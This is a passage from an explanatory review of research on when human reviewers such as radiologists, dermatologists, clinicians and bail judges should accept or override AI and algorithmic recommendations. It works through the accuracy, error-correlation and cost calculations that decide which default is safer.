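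Most of these patients had no definitive diagnosis, so five experienced chest radiologists also read every case. A finding counted as present if the probabilities they gave it averaged above 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with that panel. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the central part of the chest.

On those findings the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of its judgements and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. With the AI's help, the radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but on average came no closer to the panel's verdict, whereas clinical history brought them 4% closer to it. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

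The average effect combines gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Accuracy also improved among radiologists who had been unsure, and fell among those who had been confident that nothing was there.

The 78% figure depends on which panel set the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues built the standard from the other participants' readings instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The finding of no average gain is more reliable because it held under every standard they tried.

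Open distrust doesn't explain why the radiologists rejected correct recommendations. They had studied the AI's track record and 50 example cases before they began, and only 16% said in the closing survey that the AI was inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. However, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

### Two errors in combining judgements

Agarwal and colleagues infer two errors from the way the radiologists' estimates changed. They describe the process in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

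$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The AI's evidence is how many times more likely its answer would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. A perfect reasoner would use $b = d = 1$ and count only the part of the AI's evidence that adds to what they had already seen.

Automation neglect means giving too little weight to the AI ($b$) relative to the weight on one's own judgement ($d$), so that $b$ is smaller than $d$. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88.

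Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's reading and one's own as independent evidence when they overlap. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image and often respond to the same features. Even among patients in whom the panel found nothing, radiologists working without the AI tended to give higher probabilities where the AI did.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow is six times as common in those who have it as in those who don't. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. A radiologist who sees the shadow multiplies them by six, which gives 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI also reports 40%. The right conclusion for the radiologist depends on where the AI's figure came from.

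| Basis of the AI's 40% | Best estimate with the AI | Estimate of a radiologist who makes both errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different, equally telling sign that the radiologist overlooked | 80% | 51% |
| The same shadow | 40% | 51% |

In the first row, the AI's answer adds new evidence, so the radiologist should multiply the odds by six again, which gives 36 to 9, or 80%. In the second row, it adds none, so the estimate should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats every AI answer as separate evidence, but gives it only a quarter of its proper weight, multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and reaches 51% in both cases.

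If follow-up is worthwhile only when the probability is above 50%, the AI improved the first decision but made the second worse, because without it the radiologist would rightly not have ordered follow-up for the second patient.

A radiologist whose only error was automation neglect would have moved from 40% towards 80% in the first case, but stopped short. In the second, they would have recognised that there was nothing new and stayed at 40%. Their estimate crosses a decision threshold only if the best estimate does too, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the new decision is the one that all the evidence supports. It can still turn out wrong for an individual patient, but on average such a radiologist can't do worse with the AI than without it. The proof requires $d$ to be exactly 1, and the estimate is close, at 0.88.

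Signal dependence neglect can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI reports 25%, based on the same shadow and on the rest of the image, which is reassuring. The radiologist should lower their estimate from 40% to 25%. But because 25% is higher than the 10% of patients who have the disease, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence of disease goes up to about 47%. Similarly, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the real radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although a perfect reasoner would have given lower ones.

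Agarwal and colleagues also grouped the readings by the predicted effect of signal dependence neglect. In the 25% where the AI should still help despite this neglect, radiologists moved 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel. In the 22.5% where the neglect should send them in the wrong direction, they moved 4.2 points further away. In the other 52%, where they might overshoot, they moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by each group's share of readings, these changes nearly cancel, so the AI brought no average gain.

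The two errors are an interpretation of the numbers, since nobody observed the radiologists' reasoning. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. The radiologists may also have had little chance to do better, because a probability alone doesn't show which shadow it is based on.

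Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit the rival explanation that fear of liability makes them willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors.

### Physicians who changed their minds and dermatologists who did not

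Doctors do sometimes make better decisions after consulting AI. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. They answered four multiple-choice questions, consulted GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

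Much of the gain came from the first question, on how urgently to refer the patient, which only 12% had answered correctly at first. The study used a single case and the 2023 version of GPT-4, and it had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Still, it shows that physicians sometimes change their first answer.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists usually kept a wrong answer when the AI recommended the right one. In 2023, 223 dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw a recommendation and could then revise their rating. The researchers made 19 of the 24 recommendations correct and told the dermatologists that the AI was about 80% accurate. When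 the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%.

More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. Experience may therefore protect reviewers from bad advice partly by making them less open to any advice.

The form of the advice may explain some of the difference between the two studies. GPT-4 gave the physicians a written answer, which they could challenge on two of the questions, while the dermatologists saw a mark on a scale. Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees were more positive about chatbots that allow a conversation than about tools that give one answer with no chance to ask about it. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and neither study tested whether the form of the advice mattered.

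Some rejections of correct advice are deliberate. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI called it malignant, while 73% said they would not be less likely to biopsy a lesion they thought malignant if an AI called it benign. Missing a melanoma is much worse than taking an unnecessary biopsy, so doing the biopsy despite the AI's advice can be a sensible policy even though it means overriding many correct recommendations.

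### How one reviewer can show both failures

The dermatologists in Küper's study accepted the AI's correction in 10% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right. They were more likely to be misled by the AI, giving up the right answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where they were right and it was wrong.

Those two groups add up to 1,953 cases in which either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both. The AI was right in 71% of them, while the dermatologists' final answers were right in only 32%, so the dermatologists would have done far better by always accepting the AI's answer. Overall they relied on the AI too little, though in those 82 cases they accepted its wrong answer.

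In the radiology example, a single habit can produce both results. The radiologist who moves from 40% to 51% has relied on the AI too little if it found a new sign, and too much if it detected the same shadow the radiologist did. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI fully would correctly raise the estimate to 80% in the first case, but would also raise it to 80% in the second, when it should have stayed at 40%.

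## When is accepting the recommendation the safer default?

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI often can't tell whether it has found a sign the radiologist missed or misread a shadow they both saw. The radiologist still has to choose, so it helps to know in advance whose answer to use when nothing else about the case settles the disagreement. The safer default depends on how accurate each is, how often they make the same mistakes, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

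### Who is right when they disagree?

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A reviewer working without help is right in 75% of cases and an AI is right in 85%. Their errors are independent, which means that the AI is wrong equally often whether the reviewer is right or wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give the probability that the two disagree as

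$$1 - [p_H\,p_{AI} + (1 - p_H)(1 - p_{AI})]$$

where $p_H$ is the reviewer's accuracy and $p_{AI}$ the AI's. Here that is 1 − (0.6375 + 0.0375), or 32.5% of cases. Only the AI is right in 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% of all cases, and only the reviewer is right in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 65% of the time.

A reviewer with no other evidence should side with the AI, because the odds are about 1.9 to 1 in its favour. Overriding the AI makes sense only if the reviewer has evidence that is more than 1.9 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Suppose the scan is blurred, and blur affects 30% of the disagreements in which the AI is wrong but only 10% of those in which it is right. Blur is then three times as likely when the AI is wrong, which shifts the odds to about 1.6 to 1 in the reviewer's favour. If the figures were 15% and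 10%, the AI would still be more likely to be right.

The calculation already includes the reviewer's own opinion, so that opinion is not further evidence. Before the reviewer looks at the scan, the odds that the AI is right are 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. The reviewer will disagree with 75% of the AI's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones, so a disagreement divides those odds by three, to 1.9 to 1. The reviewer's confidence can count as extra evidence, but only if their record supports it. If a reviewer is right in 90% of the cases they feel certain about, and the AI is still right in 85% of those cases, the reviewer will be right in 61% of the disagreements among them.

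A reviewer's objection can be evidence that the AI is wrong and still be too weak to justify rejecting its recommendation. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts objected to 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, so an objection was 4.4 times as likely when the output was wrong. If these experts were checking an AI that is right 85% of the time, the AI would still be right in 56% of the cases they objected to. If the AI were right 75% of the time, most of their objections would be correct.

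### When both make the same mistakes

A reviewer and an AI looking at the same image are unlikely to make independent errors. The table keeps their accuracy at 75% and 85% and compares independent errors with a case where both are wrong 10% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong in 10% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 63.75% | 70% |
| Only the AI right | 21.25% | 15% |
| Only the reviewer right | 11.25% | 5% |
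| Both wrong | 3.75% | 10% |
| Odds that the AI is right when they disagree | 1.9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Chance that their answer is right when they agree | 94.4% | 87.5% |

Shared mistakes strengthen the case for accepting the AI's answer in a disagreement, because they leave fewer AI errors for the reviewer to notice. They also make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In the right-hand column, the AI makes 15 errors per 100 cases, and the reviewer makes the same mistake in 10 of them. A hospital that investigated only disagreements would miss those 10, even if it resolved every disagreement correctly.

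Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. They study pairs of language models, but the algebra is the same for a person and an AI. If $q_H$ and $q_{AI}$ are the two error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors,

$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = q_H\,q_{AI} + \rho\sqrt{q_H(1-q_H)\,q_{AI}(1-q_{AI})}$$

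If error rates are 25% and 15% and both are wrong in 10% of cases, the correlation between their errors is about 0.40. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found slightly lower correlations, of 0.26 to 0.34, between people and individual AI models trying to recognise synthetic images. With a correlation of 0.30, the odds in a disagreement would be about 2.5 to 1. Berger and colleagues also found that people and AI agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict in all six of their datasets, which ranged from skin cancer diagnosis to forecasting.

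When the AI and the reviewer disagree, whichever is more accurate overall is right more often, however much their errors overlap. The overlap only changes the odds. In both columns, the share of cases where only the AI is right is 10 percentage points higher than the share where only the reviewer is right, which is the difference between their overall accuracies of 85% and 75%. To choose a default for its staff, a hospital only needs to check who was right more often in the cases where they and the AI disagreed, provided that staff recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

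### What reviewers must achieve to beat accepting everything

Reviewers don't side with the AI in every disagreement, so their final accuracy depends on which recommendations they follow. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, which was developed to describe how well people tell a signal from noise. The "signal" here is a correct recommendation. Among recommendations that contradict the reviewer's first answer, the hit rate (HR) is the share of correct ones that the reviewer follows, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect ones. The accuracy of reviewed decisions is then

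$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,\text{HR}$$

The three terms cover the cases where the reviewer and the AI are both right, where the reviewer correctly rejects the AI's answer, and where the reviewer correctly adopts it. The formula assumes that their errors are independent and that the reviewer never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of $p_{AI}$. Review does better only if right overrides outnumber wrong ones:

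$$p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-\text{FAR}) > (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}(1-\text{HR})$$

For the reviewer and AI in the example, this means rejecting wrong recommendations at more than 1.9 times the rate of right ones. This is the requirement for a single piece of evidence, applied to the reviewer's overrides as a whole.

In ten datasets on which Berger and colleagues compared ways of combining human and AI judgements, people rejected 80% of the wrong recommendations that contradicted their first answer, but also 66% of the right ones, a ratio of only 1.2. In the example, a reviewer who rejected recommendations at those rates would be right in about 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the reviewer alone and 85% for the AI. To match the AI while still rejecting 80% of such wrong recommendations, the reviewer could reject at most 42% of the right ones.

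Signal detection theory also separates the reviewer's discrimination from their general willingness to take advice. The usual measure of discrimination is $d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR})$, where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For this reviewer $d'$ is about 0.43, where zero would mean no discrimination. If the reviewer kept the same discrimination but overrode the AI much less often, they could reach an accuracy of at most about 85.2%, so reviewing every case would gain only 0.2 percentage points over accepting everything.

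Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a similar condition without assuming independent errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person and the person keeps any answer on which they agree, the pair outperforms either alone only if overrides are right more often than wrong. They also counted the outcomes in seven clinical studies in which clinicians answered first, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts, for cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's. The first of the two shows how many times more likely clinicians had to be to reject a wrong AI answer than a right one to match the AI's accuracy. The second shows how many times more likely they were.

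| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 1.35 | 1.29 |
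| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Colonoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.7 | 2.7 |

Clinicians had some discrimination in every study, since all the achieved ratios are above 1. But in the four studies where the AI was clearly more accurate than the clinicians, they didn't have enough, and accepting every answer would have been better. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, so they needed less discrimination and review helped.

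The spinal X-ray and colonoscopy studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. Clinicians discriminated best in the two with real systems, well enough to meet the 1.9 requirement in the example. Real errors may be easier to spot than simulated ones, but two studies are too few to establish that, and the X-ray study had only 7 orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Trusting the AI too little, or in the wrong cases

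Guo and colleagues calculate how much a reviewer loses by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss) and by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

In a hypothetical set of 200 cases with the shared errors from the table above, the reviewer and the AI disagree in 40, and the AI is right in 30 of those. Ten of the 40 scans are blurred. The reviewer is right on 8 of these but on only 2 of the other 30. The best policy is to override the AI on the blurred scans and accept its answer on the rest, which gives 8 + 28 = 36 right decisions. The reviewer actually overrides the AI 25 times, correctly in 7 cases, and makes 19 right decisions in total.

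A reviewer who also made 25 overrides but chose them as well as possible would override on all 10 blurred scans and 15 of the others, and could expect to get 23 decisions right. The original reviewer's reliance loss is therefore 36 − 23 = 13 decisions, and their discrimination loss is 23 − 19 = 4. This reviewer would benefit most from overriding less often. Learning to recognise the blurred scans would also help, but much less if they still overrode 25 times.

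Perfect choices would bring a gain of 36 − 30 = 6 decisions over the better of the person and the AI. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by this gain so that they can compare experiments with different tasks and payments.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was why explanations of its answers didn't help. Guo and colleagues found that the excess reliance itself reduced performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a warning to trust it less would not have improved the results much.

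In another reanalysed experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time, while unaided people were right about half the time. Always accepting the AI's answer was more accurate than the participants' own decisions, whichever form of AI advice they received. Even choosing perfectly between the person's answer and the AI's would have added very little accuracy. When the AI is that much better, a reviewer can hardly improve on accepting everything.

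### When one mistake does more harm than another

To weigh a missed cancer differently from a needless biopsy, let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a miss (a false negative), $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), and $p$ the probability of disease. Doing nothing costs $p \times C_{FN}$ on average, and acting costs $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$. Acting is better when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

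*Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) is 20%. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) applies the same rule outside medicine, to an employer who might hire a bad worker or turn away a good one.

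The same disease can have more than one threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived one probability of disease above which a test is worth doing and a higher one above which a doctor should treat without testing. A recommendation too uncertain to justify surgery may still justify another scan.

Costs also change how much evidence an override needs. The evidence must exceed

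$$\text{odds that the AI is right} \times \frac{\text{harm of a wrong override}}{\text{harm of a wrong acceptance}}$$

Suppose a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy. If the AI in the first example clears a patient who the reviewer suspects has cancer, the requirement falls from 1.9 to about 0.5. Because this is below 1, the reviewer should order the biopsy without further evidence, even though the AI is probably right. If the AI suspects cancer and the reviewer does not, wrongly overriding the AI is the more harmful mistake, and the requirement rises to 7.6.

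These two figures apply when half of the patients have cancer and the reviewer and the AI are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. In screening, far fewer patients are sick, which can reverse the advice.

### Flags and clearances

An AI screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity).

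| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Share of these results that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI flags | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| AI clears | 10 | 8,910 | 99.9% |

The AI is right in 90% of cases, yet 11 of every 12 flags are false. Someone who applied the 20% threshold would order a biopsy after a flag only if they had further evidence at least 2.75 times as likely in people with the disease as in those without it. After a clearance, the evidence would have to be more than 220 times as likely. A reviewer should therefore accept this AI's clearances by default, but treat its flags as a reason to look again.

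The defaults would be different in a specialist clinic where 30% of patients had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 79% of flags would be right and 4.5% of cleared patients would have the disease. A flag would then justify a biopsy at the 20% threshold, and a clearance would still justify not doing one. If the hospital used the same software in both departments, it would need to give their staff different instructions.

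### Conditions for each default

The calculations lead to five conditions, each of which favours one default or the other.

| | Accept unless there is a specific reason not to | Keep your own judgement unless there is a specific reason to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Local tests of the current version show that it is more accurate than its reviewers | Nobody has tested this version locally, or it is less accurate than its reviewers |
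| Type of case | The case resembles those in the tests | The patient, equipment or problem is unusual |
| Private information | The reviewer knows nothing important that the AI did not receive | The reviewer knows a fact that would probably change the answer |
| Time | There is too little time for a useful check | There is time to gather better evidence |
| Effect of accepting | Staff can reverse it, or it adds protection | Staff cannot reverse it, or it removes protection |

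Accuracy matters most, because the reviewer's answer becomes the safer default in a disagreement once the AI is less accurate than the reviewer. If the AI that was right in 85% of the manufacturer's tests is right in only 70% of a hospital's own cases, the reviewer with 75% accuracy will be right in most disagreements. A small local test may not show which of them is more accurate. If the AI gets 34 of 40 local cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, which includes the reviewer's 75%. With 85 of 100 right, the range narrows to about 77% to 91%, all above the reviewer's 75%.

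Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine what a person can safely do without knowing how good the AI is, for example because the model keeps changing or the task is new. If the person knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in those predictions would be useful. Without that knowledge, giving the AI's predictions some weight is guaranteed to improve the person's own only if

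$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weakest relationship between the AI's predictions and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the strongest possible relationship between the AI's errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is due to error. The more their errors overlap, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be for accepting the recommendation to be the safer default.

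Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version, and found that human and AI errors were positively correlated in both sets of forecasts. Instructing the models to reason differently from people often weakened the correlation, but made it negative in only one of 12 attempts. The forecasts concerned world events and social science experiments, so the figures may not carry over to medicine. The general result still supports reviewers keeping their own judgement when nobody knows how accurate the current AI is, unless they are much less reliable than the AI could plausibly be.

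Private information can justify an override even when the AI is much more accurate overall. The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed "broken leg" cases in 1954. A formula may predict well how often a man goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore its prediction for this week. A doctor who has seen last month's biopsy results is in a similar position if a tool flags a nodule without access to them. Campagner and colleagues point out that people have to find real exceptions more often than they invent them. A vague feeling that this patient is different would not meet the 1.9 requirement unless such feelings had proved reliable before.

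Information that justifies overriding a recommendation also has to be new to the AI. If a doctor uses a blood test to argue against a recommendation that already took the test into account, the doctor counts it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. In the model, even a weak AI helps when it shares little information with the person. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When nearly all the information overlaps, it is best for the person to decide alone if the AI is weak, and for the AI to decide alone once it is strong enough. Showing the AI's answer to the person is never best in that case. Real reviewers may learn to use AI better, which the model does not allow for.

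Time matters because checking can make the reviewer more accurate. A doctor who is right in 75% of cases after a quick look might be right in 90% after a second test, which would make the doctor more accurate than an AI that is right in 85%. Without time for the test, the doctor is less accurate than the AI. This is one reason to follow an accurate warning immediately, as pilots are trained to do with collision-avoidance advisories. But a shortage of time doesn't make an untested AI accurate, so someone has to test it before the emergency.

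Under the override formula, the less harm a wrong acceptance would do, the more evidence the reviewer needs to justify an override. Wrongly accepting a new drug does less harm if staff can stop it as soon as a problem appears. Discharging a patient or cancelling a scan removes protection, so a wrong acceptance can do serious harm before anyone notices. A hospital could reasonably accept an AI's recommendations for extra monitoring by default but require doctors to reach their own view before accepting the same AI's recommendations to stop monitoring.

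The conditions can conflict. An untested AI might suggest rechecking a patient's allergies before an injection. Accepting is sensible because the check takes a minute and does no harm, even if it proves unnecessary. If the same AI recommended an irreversible operation, the lack of testing would be a strong reason to start from the surgeon's own judgement.

### Why not always choose the more cautious answer?

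A simple rule would be to act whenever either the reviewer or the AI suspects disease, as many dermatologists say they would when deciding on a biopsy. This rule reduces missed cases, but how many false alarms it adds depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with independent errors among both sick and healthy people. Acting when either flags a person raises sensitivity to 99% and lowers specificity to 81%. The table compares this rule with following the AI alone for 10,000 people.

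| | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% have the disease | 9 | 891 | 99 |
| 50% have the disease | 450 | 450 | 1 |

When half of the patients have the disease, the cautious rule is worthwhile if a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm, but when only 1% have it, a miss has to be at least 99 times as bad. Someone who considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should therefore reject the rule for screening.

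The extra false alarms come from people whom the AI cleared and the reviewer suspected. Since the AI and the reviewer are equally accurate, their opposing judgments cancel out, and these people are as likely to have the disease as anyone else being screened. The rule would send 900 people for biopsies even though their risk is only average. Some would have complications or unclear results, and some could have surgery they did not need.

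Campagner and colleagues similarly conclude that acting when either the clinician or the AI is suspicious can be more accurate than following the AI alone if the disease is common. If it is rare, acting only when both are suspicious can be more accurate than following the clinician alone. Berger and colleagues note that cancer screening may justify many false alarms if a miss is harmful enough, so acting on either suspicion can still make sense for a rare disease. The hospital has to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of acting on a false alarm, which depends on the action. A second look at an existing scan does far less harm than a biopsy.

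Some decisions have no cautious option. In the intensive-care simulation, the dangerous recommendations included doses that were too low and doses that were too high. A doctor who always chose the smaller dose would avoid some overdoses but leave other patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

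## Do human reviewers improve on the AI they review?

When an AI is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer improves on it only by making more correct overrides than wrong ones. Long before hospitals had AI, psychologists asked whether experts could improve on formulas that a clerk could work out on paper.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts the same way every time. He gathered about 20 studies that predicted how people would fare, such as whether they would succeed in training or break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

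*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reported nearly 100 such comparisons, with much the same result. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, although one would expect an interview to help them notice what a formula misses.

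Most of these studies compared an expert working alone with a formula working alone, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer before deciding. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one experiment that tested both situations, in which clinicians used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain damage. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians identified 58% correctly alone and 75% when they also had the rule's result. Inexperienced clinicians improved from 63% to 68%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the rule.

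### Why people find too many broken legs

The broken leg in Meehl's cinema example is an unusually good reason to override the formula. Anyone can verify it, it will almost certainly keep the person from going to the cinema, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account. A doctor's impression that a patient "looks frailer than her age" is a weaker reason, because two doctors may disagree about it, its effect on her risk is uncertain, and the formula may already reflect it through her weight or blood tests.

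Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They suggested that clinicians might beat the formula by overriding it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

Much of the problem is that real exceptions are rare. Suppose a formula chooses between two answers in 1,000 cases. It is wrong in 10 of them because they are exceptions, and right in 80% of the other 990, which makes 792 right answers. A reviewer spots 9 of the 10 exceptions but also mistakes 50 ordinary cases for exceptions. Overriding the formula in those 50 spoils 40 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones by luck. The reviewer ends up with 771 right answers, 21 fewer than the formula. To break even, the reviewer could mistake at most 15 ordinary cases for exceptions.

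That is a hard standard to meet, because every patient is unusual in some way and a reviewer who looks for a special circumstance will usually find one. Reviewers also get little feedback. An endocrinologist who dismisses a cancer flag may never hear what happened to the nodule if the patient moves to another clinic, and a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have appeared for trial. Reviewers are also likely to remember mostly the overrides that proved them right.

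### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effect of overrides in real decisions. They studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the US, who decided whether to release defendants or hold them in jail until trial. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A points system scored that risk from facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

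Misconduct rates alone would be an unfair measure of these judges, since a lenient judge releases more people, including riskier ones. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of defendants whom judge $j$ releases, $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among them, and $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 20% of those commit misconduct. If the 80% with the lowest scores would have had a misconduct rate of 17%, the judge's choices added 3 percentage points. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has a difference of zero.

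Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone with a given score or lower, which shows roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extrapolated from those judges to estimate the algorithm's results. Without this step, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

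On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The successful judges were similar to the others in experience, demographics and political affiliation, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who were similar on the facts the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues infer that the successful judges did better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such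 as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and too little to the warnings that pretrial officers had added to the file.

The less successful judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of their other defendants. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The successful judges showed no such drop. This is one way reviewers come to see exceptions that aren't there, since an ordinary defendant looks dangerous to someone who has just seen a similar one rearrested.

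Doctors might do better than these judges did. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, so they had little private information to use, whereas a doctor has normally examined the patient. The judges may also have had aims besides preventing misconduct, although the findings were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants. A court could not keep only the best 10% of judges as reviewers, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

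Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite research in which most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. But they note a contrary finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

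### Overridden drug alerts

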